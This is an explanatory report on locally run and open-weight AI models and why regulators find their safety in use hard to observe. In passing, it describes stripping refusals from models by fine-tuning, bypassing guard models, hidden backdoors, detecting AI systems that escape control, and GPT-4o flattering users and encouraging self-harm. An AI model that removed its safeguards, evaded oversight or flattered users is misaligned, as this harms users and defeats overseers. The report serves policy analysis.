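# Locally run AI models: why their safety in use is hard for regulators to see, and what could make it visible

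## What it means to run a model locally

Most people who use an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude do so over the internet, and the model runs on servers that a company controls. A locally run model is one that someone downloads and runs on hardware that they or their organisation control, which may be a phone, a laptop or a rack of machines in a hospital basement. The practice interests regulators because there is no intermediary to log requests, block abuse or report failures. They are concerned with safety at deployment, which means whether a model behaves acceptably as people actually configure and use it, as distinct from how it behaved in tests before release.

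### Weights, inference and release

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model behaves. During training, which takes weeks or months, the developer's computers adjust billions of weights until the model predicts text well. Running the finished model is called inference. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training a leading model takes a data centre, but inference takes far less computing power, and free programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama can run a model on a home computer if the weights fit.

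The developer, meaning whoever trained and released the original model, can keep the weights private and sell access, or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from a model repository such as Hugging Face. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training code. It also notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again afterwards.

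Whoever runs a copy of a model is its operator, and an operator can change the copy. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes going from 32 or 16 bits per weight down to as few as three, which saves a great deal of memory but lowers quality somewhat. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's contracts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families on the output of its own large model, R1, which gave models that fit on personal machines some of R1's ability. A model made by altering, compressing or combining released models is called a derivative. Some derivatives have been changed so that they refuse fewer harmful requests.

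### How a company supervises a hosted model

In a hosted service, the model runs on a company's servers and users reach it over the internet. Supervision starts when a user opens an account, which lets the company review past use and suspend access. Automated filters on the company's servers can then check each request. OpenAI runs prompts, answers and uploaded files through an internal moderation tool, and if it finds a problem, it typically warns the user or stops the model from responding. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists other tools, including classifiers (models that sort text into acceptable and suspect), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

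Hosting companies can also log each prompt and reply, and the log is most useful when no single message looks alarming. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a pattern across a long conversation, or across several, can still suggest real planning. When OpenAI's system flags an account, trained staff read the exchange in context and decide whether to dismiss the case, investigate further or ban the user. A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

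Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million. These totals cover breaches of any of its terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so the eightfold rise alone is weak evidence of how much harm people attempted.

A company that hosts a model can use what it learns from one user to fix the service for everyone at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks and fraud, in which the company stopped the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where it saw fit, shared intelligence with authorities. Some reports to authorities are routine. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent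 and credible risk to others. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material.

All of this comes from the companies' own accounts, and no company claims to catch everything. Tse and colleagues add that even a provider with full control of its servers sees little of what people do with the answers. An oversight body (a regulator, a public safety institute or another institution that supervises AI) sees even less, since it mostly depends on what the company passes on. Still, a company holds records, and a regulator knows where to send its questions.

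### Who controls the hardware

In a hosted service, the company running the model controls the machines, chooses the weights and can read the requests. That company may not be the developer, because any firm can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. That firm then has the power to filter and log.

A customer can instead rent a server from a cloud company and install a model on it. The cloud company controls the physical machine and knows who pays for it, while the customer decides what runs on it and whether to keep logs. Sokhansanj notes that running models in data centres generally takes substantial investment and a physical presence, which make oversight easier.

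Local deployment means running a model on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls. This clearly covers an organisation's own server and a personal device, while a rented server is a borderline case. An organisation with its own server, such as a bank or hospital, controls the hardware and all the software on it. It can log and filter its employees' requests as thoroughly as OpenAI does, but no outside company receives them. On a personal device, the owner is the operator, user and system administrator, and may be the only person who knows that the model is there.

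### What fits on which machine

Memory decides most of what a given machine can run, because the weights have to sit in fast memory during inference. The arithmetic is short:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 14 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 28 GB of memory. At 4 bits each, it needs 7 GB, which fits on a laptop with 16 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB even at 4 bits.

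Real files run slightly larger, since the formats store some extra scaling numbers and often keep sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, gives file sizes that allow a check:

| Model | Parameters | Calculated at 4 bits | Actual file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 15 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 17 GB |
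| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 58.5 GB | 63 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | 80.8 GB (mostly about 2 bits) |

The DeepSeek model shows how far people will compress a model. At 4 bits per weight, it would not fit in 128 GB of memory, the most Apple offered in a MacBook Pro between May 2024 and May 2026. So the programmer antirez published a version that stores most weights at roughly 2 bits and those more sensitive to compression at 8, averaging about 2.3.

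A model that fits in memory must also run fast enough to use. In a conventional model, the computer reads every weight once for each token it produces. For 70 billion parameters at 4 bits, that is about 40 GB per token, so a laptop that moves 546 GB a second cannot exceed 14 tokens a second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12. A mixture-of-experts model is faster because it divides its weights into groups and uses only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time and reaches 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop, though all 117 billion must still be in memory. Long conversations take up more memory and slow the output, by 30 to 50 percent beyond roughly 10,000 tokens.

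The best-equipped laptops can thus hold models of up to about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits, which is also the limit that *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, gives for machines with 128 GB. An ordinary laptop holds perhaps a tenth of that. The leading open-weight models are much larger. The investor Tunguz lists Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, at 975 billion parameters and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits, they take up about 490 GB and 1,400 GB. A server with eight 80 GB chips, or 640 GB in total, could hold Inkling but not Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes computing power and expertise.

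### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack unaided. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer tests.

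Later measurements mostly agree. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months using an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. In December, AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new simulated networks the model matched a closed model from June.

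The gap looks shorter on general ability. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and by this method it grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

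Such figures may make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Benchmark scores also do not always predict how well a model performs at work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards, but the open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

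Most of the leading open-weight models need servers, and the evidence on models that fit on consumer hardware is older. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the top score among models that fit on a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. A month later, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* recorded 51 for the best open-weight model of any size and 60 for the best closed one. Those two scores come from a slightly newer version of the index, so they are only roughly comparable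 with the laptop's. The laptop's true score is a little below 47, because the index tests models at full precision and the laptop runs them compressed. Compression to 4 bits typically lowers the score by one to three points, and the 2-bit mixture lowers it somewhat more.

### Why people run models themselves

For many everyday tasks, the gap hardly matters. Tunguz reports that local models matched cloud models on 71.3 percent of queries in 2025, up from 23.2 percent in 2023. Once a local model is good enough, people often choose it for confidentiality. Sokhansanj cites researchers who used local models to anonymise radiology reports, and lawyers who fear that a hosting company's logs could expose a client's communications or even cause them to lose legal privilege.

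Local use can also save money, since the owner of the machine pays no fee per request. But the machine itself may be expensive, and data centres use energy more efficiently because they process many people's queries together. Other users run models locally because they have no connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without any signal.

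People also run models locally to be independent of hosting companies. For some users this includes freedom from surveillance and censorship, and for many the reasons are practical. A hosting company can raise its prices, change its rules or retire a model on which a customer has built a product. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that businesses also want to train models for their own tasks while keeping proprietary data on systems they control. Safety researchers have a similar interest, and some of AISI's work requires direct access to a model's weights.

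## The argument that safety at deployment becomes invisible

Sokhansanj, an engineer at Drexel University who also practises law, argues that lawmakers have written AI rules on an unspoken assumption. They suppose that models run in data centres, where someone identifiable controls access and watches what users do. He develops the argument across a long review of the literature, but it comes down to four premises:

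1. An oversight body can act on a safety failure only if it learns of it.
2. It learns of failures mainly through the company that operates the model.
3. Local deployment removes that company.
4. Tests before release do not settle how a particular copy behaves, because its operator can change it.

According to this argument, safety at deployment goes unobserved. China, for example, blocks many foreign websites, but Sokhansanj points out that one download or a disk carried over the border is enough to put an unregulated model on a Chinese computer.

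If regulators learn about safety at deployment mainly through the operating company, removing the company takes away their best source but leaves the others. The premises therefore support only the weaker conclusion that an oversight body can still observe some of that safety, at greater cost and with gaps. They would show that nobody outside can observe it only if the company were the regulators' only source.

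Sokhansanj leans at times towards the strong version. In his preprint, *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), he writes that regulatory frameworks "collapse when deployment becomes invisible", while in the article published five weeks later he calls local AI "largely invisible" to regulators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes only the weaker claim that monitoring the use of open-weight models is "more difficult". If the strong version were true, a government could only control what developers release or accept not knowing how safe the models are in use. If the weak version is true, it can also pay for better information. Sokhansanj proposes monitoring open-source projects for early signs of dangerous models, which makes sense only if the weak version is true.

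An oversight body can also sometimes act before it learns of a failure. For example, it can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the screening works the same way whether a customer's design came from a local model, a hosted one or a textbook. But a government still needs to know roughly which failures occur to decide which protections are worth having.

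### Three things a regulator may not see

A regulator may not know that a model is running, what state it is in, or what it has caused. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) divides the subject similarly, into information on which applications contain a model, how people use them, and impacts and incidents. Sokhansanj treats these three gaps as one problem, but his argument is much stronger for some than for others.

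It is hard to find out that a model is running on a personal device, because a laptop can run one offline without sending out anything an outsider could detect. Download counts give a rough idea of demand. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. But someone may download a file and never open it, or copy it to a hundred machines. Servers that answer requests from the internet are easier to find, because researchers can scan for them.

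The argument is strongest for changes made to the model itself. Sokhansanj notes that once someone has downloaded a copy, nobody outside can see what they change in it. A regulator who discovers that a clinic runs Gemma 4 still does not know whether the clinic has compressed the model, trained it on the clinic's notes or removed its refusals. The clinic itself may not fully know how its changes have affected the model's safety. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

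Developers can reduce this uncertainty by altering their own models before release and testing the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Few other developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found such tests only for gpt-oss, though other developers may have run them without publishing the results. Worst-case tests estimate how dangerous a modified copy could become, but a regulator cannot use them to determine which version the clinic is running.

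The argument is weakest for harm a model has already caused, because that harm usually falls on someone who can complain, sue or call the police. But some harms show up only in aggregate. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* gives the example of many companies screening CVs with the same few AI systems, which could expose the same applicants to the same discrimination at all of them, though a rejected applicant would see only the individual rejection.

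### Harm that surfaces without the operator

Some of the best-documented harms from open-weight models became known without a hosting company's logs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites several incidents in which people used open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

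Outsiders also find many of the faults in hosted products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists users' reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny as sources of information about these faults. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version.

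The company operating a hosted model may not understand what it sees. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a person who asks the model to find flaws in a program may be planning an attack or trying to repair the program. The request looks much the same in both cases, so the view that is lost with local deployment was already incomplete.

Still, people often discover a harm without learning which model produced it. Sokhansanj cites a report that found incidents of generative AI use in 80 percent of the countries that held elections in 2024. Investigators could not identify the model in most cases, except for a few uses of ChatGPT that the creators had disclosed. A regulator would know that voters saw fabricated posts and videos, but not whether a local model made them or whether a safeguard would have prevented them.

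Victims can also report only what has already happened to them. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-supported groups, including some from Russia and North Korea, had tried to use GPT-4 to research software flaws, deceive people and write code. OpenAI could notice these preparations because it ran the model. If the groups had used a local model, the first sign anyone else saw might have been an attack.

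Third, people can learn less from complaints about locally run models. Everyone who used GPT-4o after the April update had the same model, so scattered reports together revealed a problem with it, and one correction reached every user. But a complaint about an altered copy on one laptop gives little information about the copy on another.

### The intermediaries that remain

Local deployment removes the company that handles requests, but other companies are often still involved. Kapoor and colleagues note that a service specialising in hosting open models knows which models its customers use, and that a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. The largest open-weight models do not fit on a personal machine, so anyone who doesn't own a server has to use them through a company.

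Regulators can also usually identify organisations that have their own servers. Many of the uses Sokhansanj describes are in medicine and law, where operators usually have an address, professional duties and a regulator that can ask them what they run. His argument applies best to private individuals and to operators who are deliberately hiding.

Even these people must get their model from somewhere. Tse and colleagues observe that ordinary users do not have to remove safeguards themselves, because a skilled team can do it once and publish the result for everyone. A regulator can find a publicly available derivative. Sokhansanj notes that open repositories also expose datasets, code, error reports and feature requests. One research group has built a system that searches such public records on GitHub for ethical violations.

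Repositories can remove harmful models they find. Hugging Face took down ChatGPT4-Chan, a model trained on posts from one of the most hateful boards on the website 4chan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

But a repository handles only the file, and people use the model elsewhere after downloading it. ChatGPT4-Chan remained available on other sites after its removal. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in March 2023, but the weights became public anyway. Casper and colleagues add that the number of models makes it hard for platforms to identify those that break their rules. A company that rents out general-purpose servers may not know that a customer is running a language model on one.

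The weak conclusion therefore holds for local use in general. The strong conclusion is nearly true for one person running an already downloaded model on a laptop, at least until the model harms somebody else. Authorities could change this only by monitoring personal computers, which Sokhansanj rejects as impractical and a violation of individual rights.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

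Besides local use, regulators also cannot see how AI companies use models internally, for instance to write code or to speed up their own research. Kwon and Casper find that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the companies use them. Employees sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and a company can keep retraining an internal model without any step that resembles a release. The leading developers therefore also use altered models unobserved, and these may be more capable than any that the public can download.

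This is a good reason for a government worried about unseen AI not to start with hobbyists' laptops, but it does not make local use any easier to see. The remedies also differ, because officials can question a company about its internal use. Kwon and Casper describe two state laws signed in late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that require large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Officials do not receive the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check what a company tells them. But both laws can be enforced against a named company, and California's also protects employees who raise concerns.

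A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know whom to ask. New York deals with this by making large developers register, which is manageable because there are only a few of them. A register of everyone with a model on a laptop would be enormous and easy to avoid.

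Anyone can download the original version of an open-weight model and check the developer's claims about it, whereas outsiders can test a company's internal model only if the company lets them. But a regulator may have no idea who is running a local model, while it knows who operates an internal one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for work on both problems, including tools to trace harmful models in circulation and infrastructure that would make authorities aware of important internal deployments.

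### Whether unseen use adds danger

A great deal of local use could go unseen without being especially dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues turn this objection into a method for judging open models. They ask about marginal risk: how much open models add to the risk that closed models and older tools, such as web search, already pose. To answer this for a given threat, an analyst has to

1. describe the threat and who might carry it out;
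2. establish the risk that exists without open models;
3. establish the defences that exist without them;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They then assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and no malicious user was known to have succeeded with an open one. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images made without consent to be considerable. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned model with others who have no technical skill, and many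 such models run on a phone.

Sokhansanj shows that regulators lack knowledge about local models, but not that these models do more harm than the alternatives. If a local model only repeats what is already on Wikipedia, it matters little that regulators can't see its output. He acknowledges that direct evidence on local AI is limited and that he extrapolates from the risks of AI in general.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged in this marginal way. Critics have since focused on the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous ones, since every step can look small while the total risk grows, and nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines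 in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers use human performance as the baseline, some their own previous model and some a competitor's. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

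OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much the choice of baseline matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Gpt-oss adds little compared with those rivals, but the same score is more worrying if the baseline is a world with none of these models.

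Judgements of marginal risk also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws is from early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected such ratings to change as models improved. By late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had found an open-weight model that matched a closed model from June in attacks on simulated networks.

Another difficulty with the objection is that measuring marginal risk requires evidence about use and harm, and local deployment makes both harder to observe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is slightly too strong in warning against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse to date as evidence of safety. Years of wide use without a catastrophe are some evidence about harms that nobody could miss, such as a deliberately caused epidemic. But they are poor evidence about fraud or election posts, where investigators may see the harm and never learn which model was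 involved.

The marginal-risk objection is therefore a better argument against restricting open-weight models than against finding out how people use them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised building the capacity to monitor these models and to act as they became more capable.

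## What is no longer recorded between a model's release and its use

An agency that wanted to monitor an open-weight model would find plenty of records from the day of its release, but very few of how people were using it a year later. Suppose a developer publishes Larch, an invented model with 30 billion parameters. A volunteer compresses it, a hobbyist removes its refusals, and a landlord installs the result on a laptop to sort rental applications.

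### Six steps from developer to landlord

| Step | Who acts | What record exists | Who holds it | What an oversight body could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publication | The developer | Weights, documentation, licence, test results | Everyone, except for tests the developer keeps private | The public material at once, the rest by asking a named company |
| 2. Copying | Repositories and their users | Upload histories and download logs, but nothing for a copy on a disk | Each repository separately | Public pages freely, logs if the repository cooperates or a court orders it |
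| 3. Compression and repackaging | The volunteer | The smaller file and its description | The repository, if the volunteer publishes the file | The published file, to download and test |
| 4. Alteration | The hobbyist | The altered weights and perhaps the training examples | The repository if the hobbyist publishes them, otherwise only the hobbyist | Published versions, but nothing about private ones |
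| 5. Installation with instructions and tools | The landlord | Settings, standing instructions, connections to other programs | The landlord | Copies from the landlord, on request or by inspection |
| 6. Daily use | The landlord | Saved conversations, if the program keeps them, and any emails sent | The landlord and the people who receive the emails | The same, plus complaints from rejected applicants |

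A developer sees how real users behave only if it offers the model as a hosted service first. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model, then a wider group could use it through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged releases because a developer can look for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls access.

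Copying then spreads any records across different sites. People can usually download a public model without an account, so a repository's log may contain little more than a network address, and other sites do not have to share their logs. The rules for using the model can also get lost. Larch's licence might forbid using it for decisions about housing, but Tse and colleagues report that such restrictions are not reliably kept when people upload derivatives, so the landlord may never see the rule.

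Compressing Larch to 4 bits per weight shrinks it from 60 GB to about 15 GB, small enough to fit on the landlord's laptop. Someone other than the developer can make the smaller version. Sokhansanj describes how the company Unsloth compressed DeepSeek's R1 to run on high-end consumer hardware. The file format that llama.cpp uses has a header field for the original model, but whoever makes the file can leave it empty or fill it in wrongly.

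Most of the information about the model itself can disappear at the fourth step. Sokhansanj reports that a single consumer graphics card and a few hundred examples are enough to retrain a model to comply with requests that it originally refused. A job this small needs no rented server, so no cloud company has an account record or bill that an investigator could request. If the hobbyist publishes the retrained model, its name may reveal the change. One derivative that Sokhansanj tested has "abliterated" in its name, a common term for a model whose refusals someone has removed. If the hobbyist shares the model only with friends, other people may never learn that it exists.

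The number of people involved also makes it hard to establish who caused a fault. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several stages of modification in different countries, and that any participant can add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. If the landlord's copy of Larch rejects applicants unfairly, the cause could be the original training, the compression, the hobbyist's changes or the landlord's own instructions, and the landlord probably knows about only the instructions.

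Most programs let the user write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every request. The landlord might use it to tell Larch to prefer applicants with steady incomes, and might also connect Larch to an email account to send rejections. The developer may have supplied a guard model, which screens requests and answers for signs of harm. Tse and colleagues say that anyone with the weights can easily bypass such a safeguard, though it still helps to prevent accidents. Nobody outside can tell whether the landlord installed the guard model.

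Some chat programs save conversations on the user's disk, so a regulator investigating a complaint might find a full history, unless the user has deleted the files or turned the feature off. A hosting company's log is better evidence in a dispute because the person under investigation does not control it.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

Suppose that four months after Larch's release, a researcher discovers that the model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. The developer trains and publishes a corrected version. For the correction to reach the landlord, the volunteer has to compress the new weights, the hobbyist has to repeat the earlier alterations on them, and the landlord has to hear about the new version and install it. The developer can't write to the landlord, because it has no record of who holds copies.

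Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reversed the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 on its own servers, without users having to do anything. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because copies on other people's machines work without OpenAI. It could stop distributing the model. Casper and colleagues accept that this can make a model much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

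This problem is milder for ordinary software, because many programs check for new versions and install them automatically, though people ignore some software updates too. But Ollama replaces a downloaded model only if the user asks it to. Some users would refuse a correction anyway, because a new version may do worse at the task they chose the old one for. For them, it is an advantage that nobody can change the model remotely.

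Tse and colleagues warn that one flaw in a popular open-weight model can spread to many of the products built on it, while a fix works only in products whose makers adopt it. They therefore recommend that developers set stricter safety thresholds for releasing weights than for offering a hosted service. If a developer decides after release that a model is unacceptably dangerous, it has to rely on others to act, for instance on repositories to take down their copies.

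### Company servers and employees' laptops

A company that runs Larch on its own servers can keep full logs, whether or not the law requires it to, but it has to handle supervision itself. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, lists monitoring usage, controlling access, safeguarding against inappropriate content and fixing security flaws among the tasks an organisation takes over when it hosts a model itself.

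Even a company that keeps logs may be unable to share them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It cites research which found that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also block sharing. Some workshop participants did not yet know how to monitor deployed systems. One asked how to monitor a system in an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks.

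Employers also have trouble finding models that staff have installed without telling them. Companies usually discover unapproved AI use by watching their networks for traffic to known AI services, and they usually stop it by blocking that traffic. When President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security gave instructions to set up firewall blocks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A firewall can cut off Claude because each request must go to a server outside the department.

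A request to a local model stays on the computer, so neither the prompt nor the answer crosses the office network. Ollama, for example, normally listens at an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The model's download crosses the office network once at most, since the employee may have downloaded it at home. If the model has tools, its web searches and emails will be visible on the network, but they look much like the employee's own.

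Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Signals in the Noise*, which examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, they say the most reliable place to look is traffic to the companies that run models. They add that outsiders can see less as systems move from the cloud to local machines. Their methods are untested on real incidents, but this loss of visibility follows from how local inference works.

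An employer can learn more from its work computers, since many organisations already use software that lists the programs and files on each one. The list can show that someone has installed Ollama or llama.cpp, or that a laptop holds a 15 GB file in a format used for model weights. If the file's digital fingerprint matches one that a repository has published, the employer knows exactly which version it is. An altered file will not match, but the mismatch alone does not show what changed.

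An inventory won't show what the employee asked the model, and a determined employee can hide a model by renaming its files or keeping them on an external drive. It also covers only the employer's own equipment. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they didn't know who was using which systems, including on personal devices. Rao and colleagues raise this problem mainly for staff who use online AI services through private accounts. A local model on a private laptop is even harder to find because it doesn't require an account. An inventory is still a sensible first request for a regulator, since a bank could state which models are on which machines without disclosing anyone's conversations.

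### Models built into phones and browsers

Some local models come with another product. Google has distributed a small model, Gemini Nano, through its Chrome browser and on Android phones, and Apple supplies one with the operating system on its newer devices. These models can run entirely on the device, so the vendor need not receive any prompts. But the vendor chooses the weights and can send out new ones through the same channel as its other updates.

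A hosting company can see requests and correct the model, while a phone vendor can correct the model without seeing requests. If Larch were built into a phone, its developer could replace the faulty version on most devices within weeks, and a regulator could ask one company which version was in circulation and when the fix went out. Phones that are offline or too old for updates would keep the fault. The vendor would also know less about how other companies' apps used its model, because an app can supply its own instructions.

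This form of local deployment is the easiest to supervise without reading anyone's messages. But that supervision works only if users can't swap the weights, and many people run local models because they want to be able to change them.

### Claude on the US military's networks

A developer can also lose sight of a model whose weights it has never published. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to its chief executive (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Court documents have since described the arrangement in unusual detail because of a dispute over it between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

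Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, partly on the grounds that it might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In April 2026 Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see the model once the Pentagon had deployed it, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

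That claim helped Anthropic's case, but the Pentagon had good reason to contest it and produced no evidence against it. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down after supplying it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The military version of Claude records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company's ban on certain uses is only a contract term. The August order favoured Anthropic but did not end the wider dispute. A month later, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

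Corrections also depend on the customer. According to the court's order, Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. Removing the model is also slow. In March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to take Anthropic's products off their systems, and Olson (2026) writes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that Claude was so embedded there that replacing it would take months. Still, the Pentagon could order a removal across its own systems, which nobody could do for every copy of Larch.

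The war with Iran is an example of this lack of access. In the first 24 hours, the US military used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang 2026, Bloomberg) reported that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to suggest points of interest and speed up decisions. On that first day, 28 February, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children.

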